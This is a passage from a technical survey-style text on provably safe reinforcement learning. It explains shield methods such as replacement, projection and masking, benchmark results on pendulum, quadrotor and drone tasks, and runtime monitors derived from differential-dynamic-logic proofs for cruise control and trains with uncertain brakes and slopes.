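A gust of 0.2 m/s² could push the drone out of the set, and this check may then find no action that it can verify. In that case the designer needs some other rule for choosing an action, and no proof covers the flight until the drone is back in the set. The tank's shield, in contrast, allows every action after an event that its model rules out.

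The amount of computation required depends on the method. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, an older technique, can handle regions of almost any shape, but its computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables and becomes infeasible beyond about four. Methods based on zonotopes and similar shapes mostly scale polynomially. Even so, Krasowski and colleagues found that converting the invariant set into flat faces was too computationally demanding for systems much larger than their quadrotor.

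### Replacement, projection and masking

A shield that can check whether actions are safe also needs a way to handle those that fail the check. Suppose the pendulum's motor accepts values from −30 to 30, only those from −6 to 6 are verified safe in the current state, and the agent proposes 15.

**Replacement** swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it:

$$a^\varphi = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=1\\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

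The replacement $\psi(s)$ may be a random safe action, here any value between −6 and 6. It may also come from a backup policy, a simple controller known to be safe. Using a backup policy takes little computation, because the shield needs only one safe action, not the whole safe set.

**Projection** chooses the safe action closest to the proposed one, in this case 6:

$$a^\varphi = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(s,\hat a)=1 .$$

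Engineers often write the safety condition in one of two other ways. The first uses a control barrier function $h$, which is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. The condition allows $h$ to fall, but more slowly the closer the system is to the edge. If the system changes at the rate $m(s) + b(s)a$, the condition is

$$\nabla h(s)\,\big(m(s)+b(s)\,a\big) \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(s)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. For a robot that drives at speed $a$ towards a wall $h$ metres away, $h$ falls at the rate $a$. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the condition becomes $a \le h$, so the robot may do 3 m/s at 3 metres but only 10 cm/s at 10 centimetres. If it might also drift towards the wall at up to 0.1 m/s, the condition tightens to $a \le h - 0.1$. The calculation is fast, but finding a suitable $h$ is hard, especially among moving obstacles.

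The other way is to plan ahead. The shield looks for a short sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, stays safe throughout, and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, give a version for bounded disturbances. In simplified form, it is

$$
\begin{aligned}
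\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{L-1}}\ & \lVert a-a_0\rVert^2\\
\text{subject to}\quad & X_0=\{s\},\quad X_{l+1}\supseteq\{f(x,a_l,w): x\in X_l,\ w\in W\},\\
& X_l \subseteq S_{\text{safe}},\quad X_L\subseteq M ,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $X_l$ contains all states the system might be in after $l$ steps and $M$ is the final region. The shield executes only $a_0$ and plans again at the next step. If it then finds no plan, it can continue with the rest of the previous one, which already allowed for every disturbance.

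**Masking** is a pre-shield, so the agent can choose only among verified actions. With a finite list of actions, the mask sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the others:

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)} .$$

With a continuous range there is no list to cross items off. Krasowski and colleagues instead shrink the whole range onto the safe one:

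$$\tilde a = (a-a_{\min})\,\frac{a^\varphi_{\max}-a^\varphi_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}+a^\varphi_{\min} .$$

A proposed action of 15 becomes 3, and a proposed action of 5, which was already safe, becomes 1. This simple version works only if both ranges are boxes with the same centre, so it may have to discard many safe actions.

The agent tries different actions under each method. An untrained agent might propose every value from −30 to 30 equally often, so that 80% of its proposals are unsafe. Under projection, it would execute exactly −6 in 40% of cases and exactly 6 in another 40%, and would rarely try the values in between. With a backup policy that always outputs 0, it would execute 0 in 80% of cases. Random replacement and masking would both spread its actions evenly over the safe range. However, random replacement still adds randomness whenever a trained agent proposes an unsafe action,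 while masking keeps the shape of the agent's own distribution. Krasowski and colleagues noticed another drawback of projection. An action on the edge of the safe range often leads to a state with a smaller safe range, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with almost no choice of action.

### What to record

A learning algorithm updates its policy from records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When the agent proposed 15 and the shield executed 6, there are four options:

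| Record | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 15 | what the executed action earned |
| Proposed action with penalty | 15 | the same, minus a penalty for the intervention |
| Executed action | 6 | what the executed action earned |
| Both | two records, one with 15 and one with 6 | penalty only on the record with 15 |

Which one works depends on the algorithm. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is on-policy, so it learns only from actions the current policy chose. Its update formula uses how likely the policy is to choose each action. If the record contains 6 in place of 15, PPO treats 6 as the policy's choice, even if the policy would almost never have chosen it, and the update can go in the wrong direction.

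Off-policy algorithms can learn from data that another policy produced. The benchmark includes three: deep Q-networks (DQN), soft actor-critic (SAC) and twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3). These algorithms estimate how good an action is in a given state. If action 6 led to a particular next state and reward, that is a fact about the environment no matter how the action was chosen.

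*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training the critic, which estimates values, on the executed action and not only on the proposed one. This is reasonable for off-policy algorithms. For on-policy algorithms, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that the record must contain the proposed action. The algorithm then learns as if the shield were part of the environment, and the convergence argument for the tank is based on the same view.

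### The benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues trained DQN, SAC, TD3 and two versions of PPO, one with discrete actions and one with continuous actions. They used ten random seeds for each setting and trained for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. No shielded agent violated the safety specification during or after training. The unshielded agents violated it during training on both tasks, even after they had converged.

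The zero follows from the proof, since the simulator drew its gusts from the same set the shield assumed. The experiments are more informative about performance. The table gives quadrotor results averaged over 30 episodes after training, for agents that recorded their proposed actions without a penalty. Rewards closer to zero are better, and "replacement" here means a random safe action.

| Algorithm | Unshielded: reward | Unshielded: violation rate | Replacement: reward | Projection: reward |
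|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | 0.94 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| PPO, finite list | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.34 |
| SAC | −0.88 | 0.96 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | 0.95 | −0.19 | −0.25 |

Averaged over all five algorithms during training, replacement earned the highest reward of the three methods and intervened least. However, projection did better than random replacement with continuous PPO, and masking did best of all with TD3, at −0.16. PPO with a finite list learned to hover without any shield and showed no violations in those 30 episodes. On the pendulum, most combinations ended up about equally good. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that two small stabilisation tasks are weak evidence for a general ranking. They also report that small numerical errors sometimes left projection's optimisation without a solution, so it needed a backup, and this problem may be more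 likely than the ranking to carry over to other tasks.

Whether the agent recorded its proposed actions or the executed ones sometimes mattered more than the choice of method. With random replacement and a finite list of actions, PPO scored −0.13 when it recorded its proposals, and the shield intervened on 2% of steps. When it recorded the executed actions, it scored −0.42 and the shield intervened on 82% of steps. TD3 scored about the same either way (−0.19 and −0.18).

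On average, recording the proposed action with a penalty worked best, and a constant penalty was enough. For PPO with a finite list of actions and a backup policy, the penalty improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.19 and cut interventions from 41% of steps to 1%. But continuous PPO with the same backup policy did slightly worse with the penalty.

### Why projection slows learning

Projection turns both 7 and 29 into 6. The two proposals earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn from the data that 7 was nearly right. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and work out how it affects two ways of training.

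One way is to treat the projection as part of the environment. An algorithm like TD3 improves its policy by following the slope of the critic's value estimates towards actions with higher estimates. A perfect critic would assign every proposal above 6 the same value, so there would be no slope to follow. In practice, the critic's errors often create some slope.

The other way makes the projection the last layer of the policy's neural network and calculates gradients through it, so the gradients account exactly for the shield's effect. But for any proposed action above 6, the output stays at 6, so its derivative is zero however good the critic is. With several action dimensions, the gradient loses only the component perpendicular to the edge of the safe set, which is the one that would bring the proposal back inside.

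Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether one treats the projection as part of the environment or passes gradients through it. For some algorithms with stochastic policies, even the updates are identical, but for TD3 they differ. On a quadrotor task similar to the earlier benchmark's, TD3 reached an average return of −49 with the projection in the environment and −66 with gradients passed through it. The shield was still intervening in nearly every step in both cases.

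The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action, $w\lVert a-a^\varphi\rVert^2$. It gives 29 a much worse score than 7, which restores the slope. With $w=2$ and the projection in the environment, TD3's return on the quadrotor improved to −43, and interventions fell from 194 to 46 per episode. When gradients pass through the projection, Markgraf and colleagues train a second critic to predict future penalties. This raised the return from −66 to −44, but training with gradients through the projection took 3 to 12 times as long.

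Their results also qualify the earlier finding that penalties help. On the pendulum, the same $w=2$ lowered TD3's return from −12 to −45. In a navigation task where the shortest route runs close to obstacles, a strong penalty lowered the return of A2C, an on-policy algorithm, from −19 to −56. The best safe actions in that task lie on the edge of the safe set, so an agent that avoids interventions may also avoid the best route.

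*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers algorithms that depend even more on gradients. They train in a differentiable simulator, which calculates how a small change in an action would change the reward, so they don't have to estimate this from samples. A shield that flattens the gradient is a particular problem for these algorithms. The paper modifies existing shields to pass on a usable gradient and tests them on three control tasks.

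### Better masks and better replacements

Masking avoids aliasing if different proposals lead to different safe actions. Continuous masking had been restricted to boxes with a common centre. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends it to convex sets (shapes without dents or holes) and compares three masks for PPO on four benchmarks. The generator mask and the ray mask did best. The generator mask lets the policy choose the multipliers of a zonotope's vectors, so every choice lies inside the zonotope. The ray mask pulls each action towards the centre of the safe set along a straight line. The third mask, which restricts the policy's probability distribution to the safe set directly, performed worse and took longer to compute.

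Replacing an unsafe action with a random or fixed one has a different weakness, because the substitute is chosen without regard to the task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a small grid world and then put new obstacles across its usual route. A shield that replaced each unsafe move with "stop" kept the agent safe but left it standing in front of the obstacles forever. Their shield checks whether following the policy would become unsafe within the next few steps. If so, it simulates safe continuations in a model of the environment, updates a temporary copy of the agent's value estimates, and uses that copy to pick the next move.

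With no steps of lookahead, the agent went round in a loop. With one step of lookahead, it found its way around the obstacles, taking on average 6% more steps than the shortest safe route. The shield still checks the move the agent finally executes, so safety doesn't depend on these simulations, but the quality of the route does. Jin and colleagues claim optimality only for fixed obstacles, a complete model and enough lookahead. Worst-case prediction becomes very cautious when obstacles move, because an obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of the grid.

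### Hardware, and agents that rely on the shield

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. Krasowski and colleagues screened 620 papers for their survey and found 47 that counted as provably safe. About six of the 47 included physical experiments, on small aircraft, robot arms and cars, including a miniature racing car.

Later trials with small drones give more specific evidence on how to use the shield in training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor, along a set path with a planning shield of the kind described above. A PPO agent that had trained without the shield tracked the path poorly once the shield was switched on. Such an agent can keep steering toward a limit while the shield keeps correcting it, which makes the motion jerky. An agent that had trained with the shield and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly, stayed closer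 to the path and needed less experience to learn. The shield also prevented violations during training, provided that each run began in a state from which the shield could find a safe plan.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) also reports real flights, with a Crazyflie 2.1 on a figure-eight course, but describes the trade-off differently. According to this paper, training without the shield and adding it later is faster and converges more reliably, but using the shield throughout is safer. The two accounts may be compatible, because a shielded agent can need fewer steps of experience and still take longer to train, since the shield has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. A finite number of flights can't confirm the disturbance bound.

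An agent trained with a shield may come to depend on it, as happened in earlier work that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues cite. The likely reason, as with the tank, is that without a penalty the agent does as well by proposing a blocked action as by proposing its substitute. The intervention rates above fit this explanation. After the quadrotor agent trained with SAC and projection, the benchmark's shield still corrected about half of the agent's actions. But these rates don't measure how the agents would behave without a shield, and neither Krasowski and colleagues nor Markgraf and colleagues report results for trained agents with the shield removed.

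Penalizing corrections should reduce the agent's dependence on the shield. Under projection, a penalty should in theory remove that dependence, because the agent could propose the corrected action itself, with the same effect and no penalty. An optimal policy would therefore never need correcting, but trained policies are rarely optimal. In the benchmark, a penalty brought interventions close to zero for PPO with a finite list of actions but hardly changed them for SAC with projection (from 52% of steps to 49%). Even a rate of zero over 30 episodes doesn't guarantee zero in other episodes. Some researchers try to phase the shield out during training, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume that it stays on and judge the agent and the shield as a single system.

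## Cars and trains: shields taken from machine-checked proofs

The invariant set that Krasowski and colleagues computed for the quadrotor is a collection of numbers valid for only one drone and one range of gusts, so the program has to recompute it if either changes. Alternatively, a person can write a formula for when each action is safe, and a theorem prover (a program that checks mathematical proofs) can verify it for every speed and braking strength at once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) used such a proof to shield a learning agent that drives one car behind another. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to trains whose brakes and track slope the designer doesn't know exactly.

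### One formula for safety

A car's computer makes decisions at separate moments, and the car moves continuously in between. A model that combines both kinds of change is a hybrid system. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for proving statements about hybrid systems. According to Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, engineers have used it to verify robot controllers, railway systems and an aircraft collision avoidance system. The typical safety statement in dL is

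$$\text{init} \;\to\; [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\ \text{safe} .$$

Here "ctrl" is the controller's program and "plant" is the physics, written as differential equations. The semicolon means "and then", the star means "any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore means that if the system starts in any state satisfying the initial condition, running the controller and then the physics any number of times always ends in a safe state. The physics may stop at any moment within a control cycle, so the formula also covers the moments between the controller's decisions.

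A dL program can leave choices open. The symbol $\cup$ means "do one or the other", and $?Q$ means "continue only if $Q$ is true". The formula must hold for every possible run, however these choices turn out, so the environment has the same role as the opponent in the tank's safety game. A learning agent will later make the controller's open choices.

The example of Fulton and Platzer is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. Let $r$ be the gap between the cars, $v$ the rate at which the gap changes (negative when the follower is closing in), and $a$ the rate at which $v$ changes. With positive constants $A$, $B$ and $T$, their model is essentially

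$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{init:}\quad & r \ge v^2/2A\\
\text{ctrl:}\quad & a:=A \;\;\cup\;\; (?G;\ a:=-B) \;\;\cup\;\; (?\,v=0;\ a:=0)\\
\text{plant:}\quad & r'=v,\ \ v'=a, \ \text{ for at most } T \text{ seconds}\\
\text{safe:}\quad & r \ge 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The controller has three options. It may always brake, which pushes the cars apart at rate $A$. It may hold its speed if both cars are equally fast. It may accelerate towards the leader only if the guard $G$ is true:

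$$G:\quad r+vT-\tfrac12BT^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(v-BT)^2}{2A} .$$

The left side is the gap after $T$ seconds of acceleration, and the right side is the distance the follower would then need to brake. Suppose $A=B=2$ m/s², the cycle lasts one second, and the follower is 50 metres behind, closing at 10 m/s. After a second of acceleration, the gap would be 39 metres and the closing speed 12 m/s. Braking would then take 36 metres, so accelerating is safe. If the follower started 45 metres behind, the gap would shrink to 34 metres, so the guard blocks acceleration.

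### The loop invariant

The star allows infinitely many repetitions, so a proof can't go through them one at a time. It uses a loop invariant, a formula $J$ with three properties:

1. $J$ is true in every initial state.
2. If $J$ is true before one round of controller and physics, it is true afterwards.
3. Wherever $J$ is true, the state is safe.

By induction, $J$ then holds after any number of rounds. The states that satisfy $J$ correspond to the tank's winning region and the quadrotor's invariant set, but they are described by a formula rather than by a table or a list of faces.

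For the cruise control, the initial condition $r \ge v^2/2A$ can itself serve as $J$. The first property is then trivial, and the third holds because $v^2/2A$ is never negative. For the second, consider the margin $r - v^2/2A$. When the car brakes, the margin changes at the rate

$$v-\frac{v}{A}\cdot A = 0,$$

so it stays exactly the same. When both cars travel at the same speed, nothing changes. When the follower accelerates, the margin starts at zero or above because $J$ was true, and it would be zero or above after $T$ seconds because of the guard. In between it follows a curve that bends downwards, whose lowest point is at one of the two ends, so it never falls below zero.

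The braking case needed only a derivative, not a solution of the differential equations. Platzer explains that this technique also works for equations with no convenient solution. The proof does not depend on the values of $A$, $B$ and $T$, so a car with weaker brakes needs a different number in the guard but no new proof.

KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for dL, checks such arguments mechanically. It breaks the formula into smaller ones until only statements about real numbers remain, which an algorithm can in principle decide. Platzer reports that fewer than 2,000 lines of its code are critical to soundness. A bug elsewhere, such as in the automatic search for invariants, may prevent a proof but can't produce a false one. But KeYmaera X passes the arithmetic to outside programs such as Mathematica, so users have to trust these programs or, where the problem is small enough, check their answers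 separately.

### From the proof to a runtime monitor

A proof can be correct even if its model doesn't match the real system. Platzer remarks that calling a verified model of a bouncing ball a "car" doesn't make any real car safer. KeYmaera X includes ModelPlex, which uses the verified model to generate runtime monitors. These are programs that check whether the system's behaviour fits the model while the system runs.

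*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes the starting point. Write $x$ for the old values of the variables and $x^+$ for the new ones, and ask whether the model has some run that leads from one to the other. ModelPlex then takes the program apart by proof steps. An open choice becomes an "or", a test becomes an "and", and an assignment becomes an equation. For the cruise controller, what remains is

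$$a^+=A\;\;\vee\;\;(G\wedge a^+=-B)\;\;\vee\;\;(v=0\wedge a^+=0),$$

together with the condition that the controller leaves $r$ and $v$ alone. This is the controller monitor. It is plain arithmetic, so a car can evaluate it almost instantly, and the steps that produced it also prove that it accepts only actions the model allows.

The model monitor checks the physics as well. If a control cycle lasts $t$ seconds, with $t\le T$, the new values must satisfy

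$$v^+=v+at,\qquad r^+=r+vt+\tfrac12at^2 .$$

Suppose the follower is 50 metres behind, closing at 10 m/s, and brakes at 2 m/s² for a second. The gap should then be 41 metres. If the sensors show 39, the monitor returns false.

Platzer gives an example of a verified model that fails this check. The model describes a ball that bounces back to its full height every time. The proof that the ball never rises above its starting height is correct, but the monitors reject any real ball, because real balls lose height.

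The monitors' formulas use exact real numbers, but computers round, so the proofs don't automatically apply to a working machine. A tool called VeriPhy closes this gap by compiling the monitors to machine code, with a chain of further proofs linking the two.

### Cruise control with a learning agent

The verified controller still has to choose among its allowed actions. A car that always brakes satisfies the model perfectly and soon loses sight of the leader. Fulton and Platzer leave this choice to reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, justified speculative control, repeats four steps:

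1. The model monitor compares the last state, the last action and the present state.
2. If they fit the model, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts.
3. If they don't fit, the agent may choose any action.
4. The car executes the action, and the agent learns from the result as usual.

As long as the model fits the environment, this is a pre-shield. Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the agent reaches during learning is safe if the dL formula is true, which KeYmaera X checks, and the environment conforms to the model. As with the tank's shield, the proof covers any learning algorithm from the first training step. If the designer supplies a fallback policy known to be safe, the proof also covers the policy in use after training.

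The model monitor never returns false if the environment conforms to the model. Like an alarm on the tank's paradise state, it can detect a surprising event only after it has happened, when the guarantee no longer holds.

In the cruise-control model, sudden braking by the lead car would be such an event. The model leaves it out because the agent sets the *relative* acceleration of the two cars. If the leader suddenly brakes, the gap shrinks faster than the equations permit unless the follower brakes harder by the same amount. A model for real traffic would have to include the leader's possible braking as a nondeterministic choice, which would make the guard much more restrictive.

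In the first experiment, the simulator matched the model. Fulton and Platzer trained one Q-learning agent with the shield and one without, on a discretised version of the task. They ran each policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those in which even full braking would not have prevented a crash. "Fall behind" means the follower braked too often and lost the leader, and "steady" means it neither crashed nor fell behind.

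| Training steps | Shielded: crash | Shielded: fall behind | Shielded: steady | Plain: crash | Plain: fall behind | Plain: steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The paper's table shows that the shielded agent had nearly six times as many fall-behind states after 1,000 steps, which contradicts the claim in the text that it had significantly fewer. The shielded agent did have more steady states, as the text states, but even after 100,000 steps it drove well from fewer than 4% of the starting states.

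Most of the difference comes from the shielded agent falling behind where the plain agent crashed. After 1,000 steps, the plain agent avoided a crash from 2,204 starting states and drove well from 1.9% of those, while the shielded agent drove well from 2.2% of all starting states. After 10,000 steps, the figures were 4.0% for the plain agent and 2.4% for the shielded agent. These groups of starting states aren't strictly comparable, but the figures give little support to the paper's conclusion that the shield makes learning more efficient. The shield worked as proved, but neither agent learned to drive well. Fulton and Platzer call the experiments preliminary and used a very simple learner.

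### When the car leaves the model

In the second experiment, the simulator changed the relative position of the cars by −2 units with 5% probability, a change the model rules out. After the three lengths of training, the shielded policies crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starting states, while the plain policies crashed from more than 10,500 each time. Fulton and Platzer attribute all the shielded crashes to the simulator's changes in position.

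The numbers are plausible, because a jump of 2 metres is dangerous only to a car with less than 2 metres of margin. At a closing speed of 10 m/s and $A=2$, the follower needs 25 metres to avoid a collision. If it has exactly 25 and a fault moves it to 23, it will hit the leader at about 2.8 m/s even under full braking. If it has 30, the same fault leaves it with 28, which is still enough.

When something has gone wrong, the agent is "justified" in speculating, so it gets a free choice of actions. This is because the controller monitor's list of safe actions comes from the model's predictions. If the road is icy and the predictions are wrong, an action on the list is not necessarily safer than one that isn't, and the list may exclude the only action that would help.

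This argument is strongest when the model is badly wrong. After a jump of 2 metres, the rest of the physics is unchanged, and braking is still far more likely to be safe than a random action from an agent that is still exploring. A third experiment gives some support to this argument. Fulton and Platzer used the model monitor to measure distance from the model, and rewarded the agent for returning to states that the model describes whenever it had left them. At the three disturbance levels they tested (5%, 25% and 50%), the number of crashing states fell from 3 to 2, from 18 to 16 and from 41 to 34. Differences this small could be due to chance.

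The shield resumes as soon as an observed step fits the model again, but its guarantee may no longer hold, because the car may now be in a state that violates the loop invariant.

### Several candidate models

A designer who doesn't know which model is correct may still be able to list a few candidates that include it. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a finite set of verified models, each with its own monitors. The agent may take only actions that are safe according to every model remaining in the set. After each step, the algorithm deletes the models that the observation contradicts, so more actions gradually become available to the agent.

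The safety proof assumes that one model in the original set is accurate and that, in every state, at least one action is safe under all the remaining models. Observations never contradict the accurate model, so the algorithm never deletes it, and every action the agent takes is therefore safe under that model.

Suppose a car's brakes deliver either their full strength or half of it. The agent has to assume half at first. Braking once would show which is correct, but the agent might never brake. Fulton and Platzer therefore add a version of the algorithm that prefers actions for which the models predict different outcomes. If, in every state, each wrong model can be ruled out by some action that is safe under all the models, this version ends up with only the accurate model, with probability 1.

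The set is built by changing a model and its proof script together. One update adds a disturbance to the equations and adjusts the guard and the proof to match. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle.

The test used a cruise control task in which the simulator multiplied accelerations by an unknown factor that stayed constant within each episode. The new method never crashed, while the 2018 method crashed 204 times in 1,000 training episodes. The new method also earned more reward.

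If no model in the set is accurate, the agent may rely on a wrong model until an observation contradicts it. If the algorithm eventually deletes every model, the agent's actions are again unrestricted. The method also needs precise measurements, because a noisy sensor reading could appear to contradict the accurate model. Feng and colleagues address measurement noise and replace the finite list of models with ranges of possible values.

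### A train with uncertain brakes

A train at position $x$ must stop before a point $e$, the end of the track that the network has cleared for it. At each control cycle, it either brakes at rate $B$ or accelerates at rate $A$. Its loop invariant says that it can still stop in time:

$$x+\frac{v^2}{2B}\le e .$$

Braking is always allowed. Accelerating for one cycle of at most $T$ seconds is allowed only if the train can still stop afterwards:

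$$x+vT+\tfrac12AT^2+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}\le e .$$

At 20 m/s, with $A=B=1$ m/s² and $T=1$ second, the train covers 20.5 metres while accelerating. It then needs $21^2/2 = 220.5$ metres to stop. So the shield permits acceleration only if at least 241 metres of free track remain.

If the designer can guarantee a braking rate of only 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 441 metres and the total becomes 461.5 metres. If the train's brakes actually deliver 1 m/s², the shield is still safe but restricts the train 220 metres too early. Measuring how the train brakes could reveal this.

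In Feng and colleagues' model of a train, a command $u$ produces an actual acceleration of $\theta u+\varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. Their proof uses bounds on these constants: a lower bound $\underline\theta$ and an upper bound $\bar\theta$ on $\theta$, and an upper bound $\bar\varphi$ on $\varphi$. The bounds are parametric, so the proof holds for any values that correctly bound the constants. The shield can therefore switch to better bounds while the train runs, without a new proof.

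The train's guaranteed braking rate is $\underline\theta B-\bar\varphi$, and a full acceleration command produces at most $\bar\theta A+\bar\varphi$. Suppose that initially $\theta$ is known to lie between 0.6 and 1.1 and $\varphi$ to be at most 0.1. The guaranteed braking rate is then 0.5, the highest acceleration is 1.2, and the shield requires 470 metres at 20 m/s. If measurements narrow $\theta$ to between 0.9 and 1 and $\varphi$ to at most 0.05, the required distance falls to 281 metres.

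The designer of such a shield has to prove four things in dL: that the invariant implies safety, that one round of controller and physics preserves the invariant, that the controller always has at least one allowed action, and that the invariant can only loosen when learning tightens the bounds, so that every state that was safe stays safe.

Without the fourth condition, new information could leave the train with no safe action. If a shield first assumed a braking rate of 1 m/s² and later corrected it to 0.5 m/s², a train going 20 m/s with 210 metres left would satisfy the old invariant, which requires 200 metres, but not the new one, which requires 400. So the shield has to start with pessimistic bounds and relax them.

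That is sound only if the unknowns, $\theta$ and $\varphi$, stay constant within a run, as the proof assumes. If the train measures its brakes on dry rails and then it rains, the dry-rail bound stays in force, but the proof no longer applies.

### An unknown slope

The slope of the track is harder to model than the brakes because it varies from point to point. Let $f(x)$ be the acceleration that gravity adds at position $x$, positive when the track runs downhill. The designer knows an upper limit $F$ on $f$ for the entire track and a limit $k$ on how much $f$ can change per metre. A measurement of $f$ at one position therefore also bounds its values nearby.

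In one experiment, Feng and colleagues used $B=4$ m/s², $F=3$ m/s² and $k=0.0025$ per second squared. With only the global limit, the guaranteed braking rate is $4-3=1$ m/s², so the train may need 200 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Now suppose the track is known to be flat where the train is. Within the next 200 metres, $f$ can rise to at most $0.0025\times200=0.5$ m/s². The train therefore slows at a rate of at least 3.5 m/s² and stops within about 57 metres. The shield uses the global limit to bound how far the train could travel, and then uses that distance to get a tighter bound on $f$.

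As the train moves, the old measurement becomes less informative. The proof therefore adds a variable for the current upper bound on the slope term. This bound grows at the rate $kv$ until a new measurement lowers it.

### Bounds from noisy measurements

A real sensor would not report $f$ exactly. Feng and colleagues assume that measurement $i$, taken at position $x_i$, gives $\omega_i=f(x_i)-\eta_i$, where the noise $\eta_i$ follows a normal distribution with known standard deviation $\sigma$. As with normally distributed gusts, no finite bound can be certain. The shield instead computes a bound that is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. With weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, it is

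$$
f(x)\;\le\;\sum_i\lambda_i\big(\omega_i+k|x-x_i|\big)\;+\;\sigma z_\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,,
$$

where $z_\varepsilon$ is the number of standard deviations that the noise exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$ it is about 5.2.

Averaging 100 measurements with equal weights divides the bound's noise term by 10 but increases the other term, because most of those measurements come from further back along the track, where the slope may have been different. With $\sigma=1$ m/s², a single measurement adds 5.2 m/s² to the bound and is useless, while averaging 100 adds only 0.52. With $\sigma=0.001$ and $k=0.002$, a fresh measurement adds about 0.005 and one from 100 metres back adds 0.2, so it is best to use only the latest one.

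Each inference uses up some of a fixed safety budget, the total probability of error that the designer accepts. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps its existing bounds on fixed quantities such as braking strength, and the train remains as safe as before. An "inference policy", which the agent can learn along with its driving, determines when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements. A poor inference policy can waste the budget without endangering the train.

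That last claim depends on two restrictions. The inference policy must choose its weights without seeing the measured values. If it could take ten measurements and keep the most convenient one, the error probability would be much larger than $\varepsilon$. It also can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle, because that measurement may already have influenced the train's motion.

Feng and colleagues prove that an agent behind such a shield stays safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the whole budget. The proof assumes that the run starts with correct bounds in a state that satisfies the invariant, and that the environment matches the model, which now includes the sensor. A sensor that always reads slightly low would produce wrong bounds every time, and averaging its readings would narrow the bounds without correcting them.

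The resulting guarantee is still based on worst-case physics, but the knowledge of that physics is statistical. The budgets add up over training. If each episode has a budget of $10^{-7}$ and training takes 10,000 episodes, the probability of any violation is at most 0.001.

### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested the framework in four simulated tasks:

- **A train on one fixed hill.** It goes up and down repeatedly, with a budget of $10^{-3}$ for the whole of training.
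- **A train on changing tracks.** The slope is different in every episode. One version has irregular tracks and a precise sensor, and the other has smooth tracks and a noisy one.
- **A robot at a river.** It must find a bridge at night with a lamp that reaches only 5 metres. Here the unknown is in the safety rule, since the robot doesn't know where it may cross.
- **An aircraft with an intruder.** The two aircraft meet after 40 seconds and must then be at least 500 metres apart in altitude.

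The last three tasks had a budget of $10^{-7}$ per episode. The table shows averages over three runs. The "fixed shield" has the same proof but never updates its bounds.

| Task | Unshielded: crashes in training | Unshielded: return | Adaptive shield: return | Fixed shield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, one hill | 110.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train, irregular tracks | 102.7 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
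| Train, smooth tracks | 94.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot at a river | 325.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft | 987.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither kind of shielded agent ever crashed, in training or afterwards. The unshielded agents still crashed occasionally after training in every setting except the irregular tracks. The adaptive shield recovered much of the return lost with the fixed shield, and nearly all of it for the aircraft. At the river, the robot with the fixed shield stayed on the bank until time ran out because it never learned where the bridge was. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and walk along the bank until it found the bridge.

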